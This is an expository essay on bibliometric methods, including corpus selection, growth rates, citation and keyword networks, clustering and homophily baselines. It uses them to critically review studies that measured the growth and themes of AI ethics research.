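# Bibliometric evidence on the growth, themes and communities of AI ethics research

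## How publications and citations are counted

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, their authors, their words and their citations. It took its modern form in the 1960s, when Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information created the Science Citation Index, a database that records which journal articles cite which others. Earlier charts of human knowledge sorted books into a preset scheme, such as a tree of the sciences. With the index, as Petrovich explains in *Science Mapping and Science Maps*, researchers could instead reconstruct a field from the citations its own members had made.

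Bibliometric studies use two kinds of analysis, usually called performance analysis and science mapping. *Design Perspective on Materials Experience* (2026), a bibliometric study of design research, uses these terms. Performance analysis produces totals, such as papers per year or citations per country. Science mapping turns the same records into a network of papers, words or people. Petrovich divides mapping into seven steps: collect the records, clean them, extract a network, adjust the strength of its links for size, draw it, add information such as clusters, and interpret the result. The researcher makes choices at every step, and several of those choices can change the findings.

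### AI ethics, AI safety and responsible AI

To count a field's publications, researchers have to define the field. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence, including questions of fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from behaving harmfully or in ways people did not intend. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people mean it to pursue), robustness (keeping it reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and interpretability (working out how it reaches its outputs). Responsible AI is an umbrella term for both, used in sources such as the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report on AI.

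These labels have no official definitions, so each study sets its own. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had to define AI safety before counting papers because no journal, repository category or shared standard had done so. Its definition covers research on making deployed AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness and alignment, as well as topics many people would class as ethics, such as explainability, unwanted bias and how to build a specific notion of fairness into a system. It excludes debate about what fairness is and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Under this definition, a paper on removing racial bias from a credit-scoring model counts as AI safety, but a paper on whether credit scoring can ever be just does not.

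### Building a corpus

The corpus is the set of papers a study selects and analyses. Most researchers draw it from a bibliographic database, which stores each paper's title, authors, abstract, keywords and reference list. Scopus (owned by the publisher Elsevier) and Web of Science (owned by the company Clarivate) are the established commercial databases, and OpenAlex is a newer, open alternative. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) compared 16.8 million recent publications that appear in all three, and found that OpenAlex records about as many references per paper as the other two. However, OpenAlex holds fewer abstracts, which is a drawback for researchers who select papers by reading or searching abstracts. The comparison also doesn't show how good the records are for publications that only one database contains. Petrovich notes that the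 commercial databases have weak coverage of books and of work in languages other than English. Some researchers collect conference proceedings directly instead of using a database, which makes sense in computer science, where conferences are a main place of publication.

The next step is to select the relevant papers, most commonly with a keyword search. In December 2021, Yu and Yu (2023), in *Qualitative and quantitative analyses of artificial intelligence ethics in education*, searched Web of Science for records that mentioned artificial intelligence, ethics, and any word beginning with "educat", "teach" or "learn", and found 880. The stem "learn" also matches "machine learning", which may explain why 40 of the records belonged to radiology and medical imaging. A year later they repeated the search using only "educat" from the three stems and found 724 records, despite another year of publications.

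A researcher can instead take whole venues, assuming that everything a specialised journal or conference publishes belongs to its field. In *Bibliometric Mapping of Computer and Information Ethics*, Heersmink, van den Hoven and colleagues (2010) built a corpus of 1,038 titles and abstracts from twelve journals and three sets of conference proceedings. This method doesn't depend on the words a paper happens to use, but it misses relevant papers published elsewhere. The researchers also still had to use judgement, because six of the journals came from adjacent fields, and they took only the articles related to information and communication technology from those.

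A classifier can be trained to label articles using a sample that people have already labeled. At ETO, CSET staff marked articles as AI safety or not, refining the definition as they went. ETO then assembled simple rules based on keywords and clues such as publication year, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time. It used these rules to roughly label a large training set, then trained the classifier on that set. ETO ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its data source, and asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

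In LLM classification, researchers write their definition as an instruction, and a large language model assigns each paper a category based on its title and abstract. This method doesn't require thousands of labelled examples, but researchers still need a sample labelled by people to measure how often the model errs. The results can also change with the wording of the instruction or the version of the model.

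When a field is a small part of the whole, even a low error rate can distort its paper count. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 papers belong to the field. A classifier finds 400 of them and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the other 9,500, which makes 190. Its recall, the share of relevant papers that it finds, is 80 percent, but its precision, the share of accepted papers that are relevant, is only 68 percent. The reported total of 590 is 18 percent too high, and nearly a third of the corpus is about something else. Better software will not settle which papers belong to the field. Petrovich points out that research areas have no objective boundary against which to check the selection, because researchers, journals and funding agencies keep renegotiating it.

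Cleaning the data is the last step and takes longer than outsiders expect. Databases contain duplicates, misspelled names and faulty references. Two researchers with the same name may appear as one person in the data, which can make a collaboration map show a link between groups that have never worked together.

### Counting papers and measuring growth

Once the corpus exists, researchers usually begin with the number of papers per year. To sum up a rise in one figure they use the compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would carry the first count to the last:

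g = (N_end / N_start)^(1/t) − 1

Here t is the number of years between the two counts. The doubling time, in years, follows from it:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

If a hypothetical field had 200 papers in 2018 and 800 in 2024, then t is 6 years and the annual growth rate g is the sixth root of 4, minus 1, or about 26 percent. The doubling time is three years, because the number of papers doubles twice in six years.

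The formula uses only the first and last values. A field whose output was flat for five years and quadrupled in the sixth would have the same growth rate as one that quadrupled steadily over six years. A small starting count also produces a high rate. Going from 4 papers to 64 in four years is growth of 100 percent a year, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 over the same period is only 19 percent a year, though it adds a thousand papers. The last year's count may be incomplete, because databases take time to add new publications.

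A field can publish more papers without receiving a larger share of researchers' attention. For example, if AI research as a whole grew from 20,000 papers to 80,000 while a hypothetical field within it grew from 200 to 800, the field's share would stay at 1 percent. Counts by country or institution also depend on how papers with authors in several of them are credited. A paper with authors in three countries adds one to each country's total under full counting, but a third under fractional counting. Fractional counting therefore makes the national totals sum to the number of papers.

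### Four kinds of link

Mapping starts from relations between items. Five invented papers are enough to show how researchers compute them.

| Paper | Year | Authors | Keywords | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2018 | Ahmed, Brandt | fairness, privacy | none |
| B | 2019 | Brandt, Costa | fairness, transparency | none |
| C | 2020 | Dietrich | robustness, transparency | B |
| D | 2021 | Ahmed, Brandt | fairness, privacy | A, B |
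| E | 2022 | Costa, Dietrich | fairness, robustness, transparency | A, B, C |

*Visualizing bibliometric networks* (van Eck and Waltman, 2014) defines two papers as having a co-citation link if a third paper cites both, and the strength of the link as the number of papers that do so. For example, if paper D cites A and B, and paper E cites A, B and C, the A–B link has strength 2, and the A–C and B–C links each have strength 1. D and E have no co-citation links because no paper has cited them yet.

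Bibliographic coupling instead links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and the strength of the link is the number of references they share. D and E share A and B, so their link has a strength of 2. C shares one reference, B, with each of them. A and B cite nothing, so the oldest papers in this example have no links. The difference matters for a young field because coupling connects papers as soon as they appear, whereas co-citation links form only when later papers cite both works, and can keep changing for decades.

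Keyword co-occurrence is the number of papers in which two terms appear together in the title, abstract or keyword list. Fairness and privacy co-occur twice (in A and D), fairness and transparency twice (B and E), robustness and transparency twice (C and E), and fairness and robustness once (E). The method doesn't account for what words mean, so, as Heersmink and colleagues point out, it treats "virtual reality" and "virtual world" as separate topics and merges the different senses of "right".

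A co-authorship network links people who have written a paper together. The link between Ahmed and Brandt has strength 2, and the Brandt–Costa and Costa–Dietrich links each have strength 1. Petrovich warns that authorship is an imperfect measure of collaboration, since some contributors are not listed as authors and some listed authors contributed little. Papers with long author lists also weigh heavily in the network, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 links and a paper with two creates one.

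Citations raise the same problem. If 100 papers cite the same work, each gains a coupling link to the other 99. Van Eck and Waltman therefore recommend giving each of these links a weight of 1/99, so that a shared reference adds a total weight of 1 to each paper's links, however many papers cite it.

### From links to clusters

Raw strengths mislead because big items have more of everything. In an example from van Eck, Waltman and colleagues (2010), in *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping*, two journals publish very similar articles, but one publishes ten times as many. It will collect roughly ten times as many co-citations with every other journal without being any closer to them in subject. VOSviewer, a free mapping program by van Eck and Waltman that many of the later studies use, corrects for this with a measure called association strength. In the form that Waltman,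 van Eck and Noyons (2010) give in *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks*, it is

sᵢⱼ = 2m·cᵢⱼ / (cᵢ·cⱼ)

where cᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between items i and j, cᵢ and cⱼ are the total link strengths of each item, and m is the total for the whole network. The result is the observed strength divided by the strength one would expect if links fell at random among items of that size. A value of 1 means that two items occur together about as often as chance predicts.

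In the invented set, the keyword totals are 5 for fairness, 4 for transparency, 3 for robustness and 2 for privacy, and m is 7.

| Keyword pair | Co-occurrences | Association strength |
|---|---|---|
| fairness, privacy | 2 | 2.80 |
| robustness, transparency | 2 | 2.33 |
| fairness, transparency | 2 | 1.40 |
| fairness, robustness | 1 | 0.93 |

Three pairs with equal counts now differ in strength. Privacy occurs only with fairness, so the link between them is strong relative to its count, while fairness occurs with every other term.

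VOSviewer then places the items on a flat map, with strongly associated items close together. The distances are approximate, sometimes unavoidably. Petrovich gives the example of four items that are all equally far apart, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. A flat map can keep only three of them equally far apart, so the fourth lands in the middle and wrongly appears central to the field.

Community detection sorts a network into clusters that have more links inside them than chance would produce. It does not depend on the picture. For every pair of items in the same cluster, VOSviewer subtracts a constant γ (the resolution parameter) from their association strength, then adds up the results. It searches for the division with the highest total. With γ at 1, the best division of the four keywords puts fairness with privacy and robustness with transparency, for a total of 3.13. Putting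 all four in one cluster would give only 1.47, because privacy never occurs with robustness or transparency and each of those two pairs lowers the total by 1.

The number of clusters therefore depends on γ. At 0.5 the same four keywords form one cluster, and at 2.5 they form three. Waltman and colleagues tried several values on the literature of information science and chose 2 because it gave a satisfactory level of detail. Heersmink and colleagues similarly chose the number of clusters that was easiest to interpret. This is a reasonable way to draw a map, but it means that a finding such as "the field has five themes" depends partly on the researchers' choice of setting and partly on the literature itself.

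Other programs maximise a related score, modularity, which compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected by chance. The popular Louvain method starts with each item in its own cluster, moves items one by one into whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most, then treats each cluster as a single item and repeats. Modularity can overlook small clusters, though adjusting the resolution parameter helps. *Design Perspective on Materials Experience* treats values above 0.7 as strong clustering, but no threshold settles whether the clusters are real, because a search for the best division will return one even from random links. Yanchenko and Sengupta (2021), in *A generalized hypothesis test for community structure and homophily in networks*, provide a formal statistical test for this problem. The studies of AI ethics mostly rely instead on whether the clusters make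 sense to people who know the field.

### Homophily and its baseline

When researchers already know the groups in a network, such as ethics authors and safety authors, they can measure how separate the groups are by homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Chance alone may produce a homophily of 68 percent, so that figure does not by itself show that the groups are separate.

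The reason is simple arithmetic, which the University at Albany's *A Simple Model for Measuring Homophily* (2015), a course handout, sets out for friendships between boys and girls. Let one group make up a share p of the authors and the other a share 1 − p. Draw two authors at random and link them. Both come from the first group with probability p², and both from the second with probability (1 − p)². So random pairing alone gives a same-group share of

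p² + (1 − p)²

With two equal groups, the share of same-group links expected by chance is 0.50. With 80 percent ethics authors and 20 percent safety authors, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If researchers observe 85 percent same-group links in the second case, it is useful to compare the 15 percent of links that cross groups with the 32 percent expected by chance. Cross-group links are then less than half as common as expected.

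In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of homophily research in sociology, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call the homophily expected from group sizes alone "baseline homophily" and any excess "inbreeding homophily". The excess does not have to reflect anyone's preference, because people meet in schools and workplaces that have already sorted them. Two researchers may write together because they share a laboratory. Group size also affects the two sides unequally. In the 80/20 field, random pairing would give a safety author 80 percent of co-authors from ethics and an ethics author 20 percent from safety, so the smaller group would look more outgoing just because it is smaller.

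Head counts are a crude baseline when one group collaborates more than the other. If safety authors are 20 percent of the people but account for 40 percent of all link ends, the share of links expected to fall within groups by chance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. An observed 68 percent, which head counts would predict, is then higher than chance. Careful studies therefore compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version made by shuffling the links many times while keeping each author's number of links the same.

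Errors in the group labels also distort the results. Labels often come from a program that reads an author's papers, and *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions*, by Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, shows that predicting each person's category does not in general give an unbiased estimate of homophily. If two groups never work together and a program mislabels one author in ten, independently of the others, a link will look like a same-group link only when both labels are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is 0.81 + 0.01, so about 82 percent of links would appear to be within a group, although all of them are.

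### What a citation records

Citations are easy to count, but authors cite for different reasons. The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that scientists cite to acknowledge intellectual debts, which would make citation counts a fair measure of influence. Others hold that scientists cite to persuade, borrowing the authority of well-known names to defend their claims. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviewed 41 studies of citing and concluded that authors cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons, and that only a small share of citations mark an important influence.

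Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, report that studies have classed up to 50 percent of citations as perfunctory, meaning routine mentions that add nothing of substance, and up to 40 percent as persuasive. These are upper values from studies with differing definitions, not averages. In a large survey that they cite, 9,380 authors in 15 fields answered questions about 17,154 of their own citations, and 54 percent of those citations had had little or no influence on the citing author. Most studies also find that 10 to 20 percent of citations contain some error.

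Natural scientists rarely cite work to criticise it outright. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) mentions an analysis of one immunology journal in which 2.4 percent of citations were negative. Philosophers cite work to disagree with it far more readily. AI ethics draws on both philosophy and computer science, so a heavily cited AI ethics paper may be one that others build on or one that they often criticise, and readers can't tell which from the citation count alone.

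Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. If each paper has 20 references, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year produces 20,000 citations, while one that publishes 10,000 produces 200,000, so its most popular works can reach totals that are impossible in the smaller field. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and review articles tend to attract more of them than original research. Citations between two fields, like co-authorship, need to be compared with what chance would produce. If 80 percent of the available papers are about ethics, a safety researcher who picked references at random would take about 80 percent of them from ethics.

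Much of this is less damaging for mapping research than for judging individual papers. A courteous mention in an introduction is poor evidence of influence but decent evidence that two papers concern the same subject. Bornmann and Leibel distinguish between noise and bias. Noise is random scatter in what authors choose to cite, and it tends to average out over thousands of reference lists. Bias is a systematic lean that remains however many lists are counted. If the members of two communities avoid citing each other out of habit or dislike, the map will place their subjects further apart than the content of the papers justifies.

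## Ethics in computing and AI research up to 2017

Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, recount that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1948 that computing machines had great potential for good and for evil, and that some scholars date computer ethics from his work. By the late 1980s, computer ethics had textbooks and was acquiring its own journals. The two specialised AI ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), began in 2018. To measure AI ethics research before then, researchers have to look for it inside larger literatures, mainly computer ethics and technical AI research.

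### AI on the maps of computer ethics

Heersmink and colleagues made the first bibliometric map of computer and information ethics from their corpus of 1,038 articles published from 2003 to 2009. A program extracted the 1,368 noun phrases that occurred at least six times in the titles and abstracts. The researchers removed 661 phrases, such as "author" and "preparation", by hand as irrelevant, and an algorithm picked the 400 most specific terms from the rest. VOSviewer then mapped those terms by keyword co-occurrence and sorted them into three clusters.

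The three clusters have the large terms "privacy", "internet" and "ethics" at their centres. The privacy cluster contains surveillance, informed consent, cameras and government regulation. The internet cluster covers blogs, online games, friendship and political participation. The ethics cluster covers moral theory, the teaching of ethics and the professional duties of computer specialists.

Robots and AI are in the ethics cluster, next to databases, cyborgs and software agents, but they were minor topics. "Internet" occurred 228 times, "robot" about 34 times and "artificial intelligence" about 15 times. The published table gives conflicting figures for some terms, so the smaller numbers are approximate. Artificial intelligence ranked 25th among technology terms, one place below the telephone. Within the ethics cluster, "moral agent", "moral agency" and "artificial agent" formed a small group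 close to the names of Floridi and Sanders, who wrote on that subject. This suggests that much of the field's interest in AI was philosophical and concerned whether a machine could be a moral agent. The 30 most frequent ethical terms include privacy, responsibility and transparency, but not fairness, bias, discrimination or accountability, which later became central to AI ethics.

The position of AI on this map is based on few articles, and Heersmink and colleagues warn that rare terms can appear in odd places. "Child pornography", which appeared in four articles, was placed far from both "child" and "internet". Word choice also affects the clusters. "Personal data" and "data protection" were grouped in the ethics cluster, away from "privacy", which the researchers attribute to European and American authors preferring different terms.

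A 2018 keyword mapping of digital ethics, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, covered 8,031 publications, only 717 of which came from the two specialised journals it included in full. The rest were Web of Science articles from 2000 to 2016 that scored highly enough on a weighted list of search terms, such as "privacy", "big data" and "informed consent". The map's four clusters were law, medicine, business and computer security, which followed academic disciplines more than moral values. "Autonomy", for example, usually referred to a patient's right to decide in medical papers and to a machine's ability to act without a person in computer science papers.

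Yearly output in that corpus rose about tenfold, to almost 1,200 publications in 2016, while scientific publishing as a whole doubled. Output grew fastest in computer science. But much of this literature concerns data protection and encryption, so its growth is weak evidence of growth in AI ethics research.

Steinerová and Ondrišová (2024), in *Information Ethics in Light of Bibliometric Analyses*, tracked a single term, "information ethics", over a longer period. They searched Web of Science for the phrase in May 2023, kept 469 records and divided them into four periods.

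| Period | Records | Records per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–2005 | 57 | 3 |
| 2006–2012 | 143 | 20 |
| 2013–2019 | 185 | 26 |
| 2020–May 2023 | 84 | about 25 |

Steinerová and Ondrišová describe this as increasing interest, but the yearly rate has barely changed since 2013. The topics did change. The researchers grouped the most frequent two-word phrases in the abstracts into clusters. In 2013–2019, a "machine ethics" cluster, which included autonomous systems, moral agents and sex robots, accounted for about 5 percent of the phrase occurrences. In 2020–2023, a cluster named "artificial intelligence" accounted for about 18 percent, although it also contained general phrases such as "digital age" and "information science".

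They conclude that the ethics of AI is the field's most significant trend. The direction is clear enough, but "artificial intelligence" is not among the ten most frequent keywords for the whole period. The conclusion also draws on their earlier reading of the literature and a survey of Czech and Slovak experts. An established field seems to have taken up AI as a topic without growing much itself. The data exclude authors who wrote about AI ethics without ever using the phrase "information ethics", who may well be the majority.

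### Ethics words in 110,108 titles

In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) set out to measure how much attention AI researchers themselves paid to ethics, which none of these maps shows. They searched the titles of 110,108 papers, most of them published between 1981 and 2017. Of these, 59,352 came from six conferences and 50,756 from computing journals. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning: AAAI, IJCAI, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). The other two, ICRA and IROS, cover robotics and supplied 58 percent of the conference papers.

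Prates and colleagues compiled 28 keywords from several discussions of AI's social effects, including a Royal Society report and the call for papers of the first AIES conference. Some are plainly ethical, such as "ethics", "moral", "racist" and "accountability". Others name a social concern, such as "privacy", "unemployment" and "workforce". The list also includes "secure", "security", "fool", "fooling", "law" and "society", which often appear in titles that have nothing to do with ethics. To reduce irrelevant matches, the researchers dropped "control", because roboticists use it for control systems, and "social", because it mostly matched "social networks". They then removed the remaining irrelevant matches by hand, but did not report how many.

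The measure is the average number of keyword matches per title, so a title with two keywords counts twice. Averaged over five-year periods, the rate at the conferences stayed at or below about 0.012, or 12 matches per 1,000 titles. At computing journals it reached about 0.08, or 80 per 1,000.

The journal figures are less trustworthy. In the yearly data, a group of IEEE journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems has a rate of 0.32 in 1992 and 0.14 in 2017, far above the stated maximum. The 1992 rate would mean that nearly a third of the titles in these journals concerned ethics, which is hard to believe, and Prates and colleagues do not explain it.

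The conference data look more plausible, and the numbers are very small. This table gives the keyword matches for the last five years. A dash means the researchers list no figure.

| Year | AAAI | IJCAI | NIPS | ICML | ICRA | IROS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2014 | 5 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2015 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 2016 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
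| 2017 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

The total tripled in four years, but the increase was only 16 matches, and the conferences were growing too. The rate per title showed no steady rise at any venue in the 2010s. At AAAI it was 0.019 in 2011 and 0.010 in 2017, and at IJCAI it was 0.010 in 2013 and 0.011 in 2017. Over the longer run, Prates and colleagues saw signs of growing interest at these two conferences and called the data for the other four inconclusive.

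As a baseline, the researchers ran the same search with a "classical" set of established AI terms, such as "reasoning", "planning", "logic" and "learning", and a "trending" set, with terms such as "deep learning", "neural network" and "self-driving". Both sets were far more common than the ethics words at AI conferences, and the gap was larger in robotics. The trending terms peaked in the late 1980s, during an earlier wave of work on neural networks, and rose again from the early 2010s, but the ethics words did not rise substantially with them.

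This comparison shows that ethics was a small topic, but not that researchers neglected it. The classical set includes "learning", "robot" and "robotics", which are the conferences' main subjects, so almost any specialised topic would look small next to them. A fairer comparison would use another narrow topic, such as energy use or medical applications.

### Titles and abstracts

A search of titles may miss papers that discuss ethics only in the abstract. To test this, Prates and colleagues used the abstracts they had for some of the AAAI and NIPS papers to calculate how often a keyword in a paper's abstract also appears in its title. The figure was 11.53 percent for ethics keywords and 8.71 percent for the other keywords.

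Suppose ethics words occur 1,000 times in a set of abstracts and the other keywords 10,000 times, a ratio of 10 to 1. Titles would then contain about 115 of the ethics words and 871 of the others, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Counting titles would therefore understate the gap, and the researchers conclude that searching all abstracts would widen it.

The same percentages mean that a title search misses almost nine out of ten ethics words in abstracts. It is therefore a poor way to estimate how many papers mention ethics, even if it is adequate for comparing topics. These misses also imply that the rate should be several times higher in abstracts than in titles, but Prates and colleagues found that it was almost the same, with a peak of about 0.01 at AAAI and 0.004 at NIPS. Both findings can be true only if most of the ethics words in titles are missing from the same papers' abstracts, which seems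 unlikely.

### What the keyword list catches and misses

Comparing titles with abstracts does not test whether the keywords are well chosen. The list lacks "fair", "fairness", "discrimination", "transparency", "explainable" and "trust", and it includes bias only in the phrase "machine bias". Of the three words in FAccT's name, it contains only accountability. The list would miss a paper called "Learning fair classifiers" but count one on secure wireless networks unless someone removed it by hand. "Fooling" probably picks up work on images altered to trick a classifier, which most researchers would now call AI safety.

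Two of the three original researchers later tested the keyword list. In *Measuring Ethics in AI with AI*, Avelar, Audibert and colleagues (2021) collected 1,425 papers filed under both "Computers and Society" and an AI category on the preprint server arXiv. They labelled 290 by hand as ethics-related or not, and checked the keyword search against those labels. The search had a precision of 68 percent and a recall of 45 percent. For every 100 ethics papers, it would find 45 and wrongly add about 21 others, giving a total of 66, which is about a third too low.

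Precision may be lower for the conferences, because ethics papers were much rarer there than in this test collection, where they made up more than a fifth. But Prates and colleagues removed bad matches by hand, which would raise precision. The test used abstracts as well as titles, so recall is probably below 45 percent for a search of titles alone.

Avelar and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. In a sample of journal titles, the keywords matched "Secure program partitioning" and a paper on a "square-law" signal detector, neither of which the researchers considered to be about ethics. When they trained a simple classifier on their labelled papers, the words it weighted positively included "bias", "discrimination", "fair", "fairness" and "trust", none of which is on the original list as a separate keyword.

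The classifier they used to recount the conference papers also made mistakes, such as labelling a paper about slag foaming in electric furnaces as ethics-related. Because the dataset contained only four AAAI titles for 2000, this one error put the ethics share for that year at 25 percent. The classifier found more ethics papers than the keyword search in most years of AAAI abstracts, but far fewer at NeurIPS. It also showed ethics declining at AAAI in the most recent years. Both methods showed an upward trend at NeurIPS.

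Some of this uncertainty comes from human judgement. The researchers labelled papers independently and settled differences by majority vote, but they rarely agreed unanimously on titles that the two methods classified differently. For example, two out of three considered a paper on privacy-preserving face detection to be ethics-related. No keyword list can give a correct count if experts disagree about which papers belong in it.

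### The starting point for later growth

Many readers met these figures through the Stanford AI Index, whose *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) reprinted the original count and described papers with ethics keywords as a small fraction of the total that was "rising fast". The AI Index (2021) extended the title search to 2019 with the same 28 keywords and reported that the number of matching papers had more than doubled since 2015, while the average per title stayed low. Both statements can be true because AI conferences were expanding quickly. Attendance at NeurIPS and ICML, for example, grew more than eightfold between 2012 and 2019. The extended count also omits "fairness" and "bias", which matters more in later years, when more researchers were using those words.

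Borenstein and colleagues provide a simpler baseline from a Google Scholar search for articles and books with both "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" or "ethical" in the title. They found 71 from 1985 to 2014, then 10 in 2015, 21 in 2016 and 45 in 2017, so more appeared in those last three years than in the previous thirty. This search is much stricter than the keyword list. It excludes papers on secure networks, but also every paper on algorithmic fairness or privacy whose title doesn't name both AI and ethics.

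By 2017, explicit work on AI ethics amounted to a few dozen titles a year in Google Scholar and about one keyword match per hundred titles at AAAI and IJCAI. Because these numbers are so low, growth figures depend heavily on the first year chosen. Borenstein and colleagues found 334 titles for 2019, which is 33 times the number for 2015 but only seven times the number for 2017. The new conferences also changed what researchers could count. A keyword search might miss a fairness paper at NIPS in 2016 because it contained none of the 28 keywords, but the same paper at FAccT in 2018 would enter any corpus built from that conference's proceedings.

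## AI ethics articles in Scopus, Web of Science and other databases

Most articles on AI ethics appear outside the two specialised conferences, in journals of philosophy, medicine, education, business and engineering. Researchers find them by searching general databases for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "ethics". *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and very small study of this kind, sorts 37 author keywords that recurred across 83 papers into nine categories. Later searches have returned from 234 to almost 18,000 records. These totals differ mainly because researchers searched for different things, although the field also grew.

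### Seventy years of papers in Microsoft Academic Graph

*A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Chuang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a July 2021 search of Microsoft Academic Graph, a very large database that Microsoft has since closed. The search for artificial intelligence and ethics found 1,585 papers going back to 1952. The last row of this table is that total minus the papers from the periods the study reports.

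| Period | Papers | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 166 | 4 |
| 1990–1999 | 147 | 15 |
| 2000–2009 | 453 | 45 |
| 2010–2019 | 720 | 72 |
| 2020–July 2021 | 99 | about 66 |

Output tripled from the 1990s to the 2000s, growing about 12 percent a year, and then growth slowed to about 5 percent a year. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the field has evolved dramatically, but their data do not show the surge that Borenstein and colleagues found on Google Scholar between 2015 and 2019.

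The rankings suggest that the search returned many papers that have little to do with the ethics of AI. The journal with the most papers is *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, with 63, followed by *The International Journal of Robotics Research*, with 33. The most productive authors are Oussama Khatib, who designs robots, with ten papers, and Igor Verner, who studies how to teach robotics, with nine. The most cited paper appeared in *Annals of Surgery* in 2004, and the top keywords include "robotics", "robot" and "curriculum". Microsoft's software assigned every paper to fields of study, one of which was "engineering ethics". If the search matched that label, it would have returned many papers about engineering courses and the engineering profession.

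The 286 papers attributed to the United States are 18 percent of the 1,585 papers, not 47.59 percent as reported in the abstract. The published percentage fits a total of 601, which must be the number of papers for which the database recorded a country. The country is unknown for the other 984.

### Three phases and seven issues

*AI Ethics: A Bibliometric Analysis, Critical Issues, and Key Gaps* (Gao et al., 2024) focuses more on how the subject changed than on who led it. Gao and colleagues drew mainly on Scopus and used keyword patterns to divide the period from 2004 to 2023 into three phases. The subject was taking shape during the incubation phase, which lasted until 2013. From 2014 to 2019, the literature concentrated on giving machines human-like attributes. Since 2020, it has emphasized human-centric AI, meaning systems designed around the people who use them or are affected by them.

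They also name seven issues that researchers continue to debate:

- the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but by the time its harms are clear it is hard to change
- the status of AI, including whether a machine could deserve moral consideration
- transparency and explainability
- privacy
- justice and fairness
- "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, and the enfeeblement of people who come to depend on machines
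- superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans

Gao and colleagues derived the phases from keywords but chose the issues by reading the literature, so the list of issues doesn't show how many papers deal with each one. Superintelligence may be on the list because it matters, even if few of the papers discuss it. Many people would assign it to AI safety, and it does not stand out in the keyword maps from the other database searches.

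The two gaps they identify are also proposals. One is a "large ethics model", which would use the methods behind large language models instead of relying on ethical theories and principles. The other is AI identification, a way to identify and rate individual AI systems.

### Web of Science and Scopus since 2020

For *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026) ran the same search in Web of Science and Scopus on 9 March 2025. Each record had to mention AI or chatbots and include either a word beginning with "ethic" or "moral" or a phrase such as "social impact" or "social responsibility". They kept English-language research and review articles from 2020 onwards, which left 10,500 records in Web of Science and 9,860 in Scopus.

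The reported annual growth is only 10.62 percent in Web of Science and 9.43 percent in Scopus, although output reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The rates are low because the calculation ends in 2025, for which the databases had only about two months of articles. The compound growth formula gives exactly these rates with 2025 as the last year. Ending in 2024 instead gives 60 and 62 percent a year, which means output doubled about every year and a half.

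Korobkova, Masalimova and colleagues (2025) conducted a much smaller Scopus study, *Bibliometric insights into artificial intelligence’s ethical and social dynamics*. They searched for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "social impact of AI", screened titles and abstracts, and kept 234 records.

| Year | Tararina, Web of Science | Tararina, Scopus | Korobkova, Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 652 | 617 | 16 |
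| 2021 | 1,086 | 900 | 24 |
| 2022 | 1,323 | 1,174 | 27 |
| 2023 | 2,063 | 1,947 | 69 |
| 2024 | 4,296 | 4,254 | 47 |
| Annual growth, 2020–2023 | 47% | 47% | 63% |
| Annual growth, 2020–2024 | 60% | 62% | 31% |

The small corpus grew fastest up to 2023. With 2024 included, it grew slowest by far, because its count fell by a third that year while the counts for the other two doubled. A real fall in 2024 seems unlikely. Korobkova and colleagues may have searched before Scopus had finished adding that year's papers, or their screening may have removed more of the recent ones. In either case, a difference of 22 papers was enough to halve the corpus's growth rate.

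The two large counts are more reliable. In both, the number of articles rose steeply in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The increase in 2022 was only 22 percent in Web of Science and 30 percent in Scopus, so the common description of a boom "since 2021" dates the surge too early.

### What else the search caught

Tararina and colleagues list a focus on AI's ethical or social effects among their inclusion criteria. Removing duplicates reduced the Web of Science set from 10,538 records to 10,500 and the Scopus set from 9,967 to 9,860. These are also the final totals, so the researchers apparently removed no articles for being off topic.

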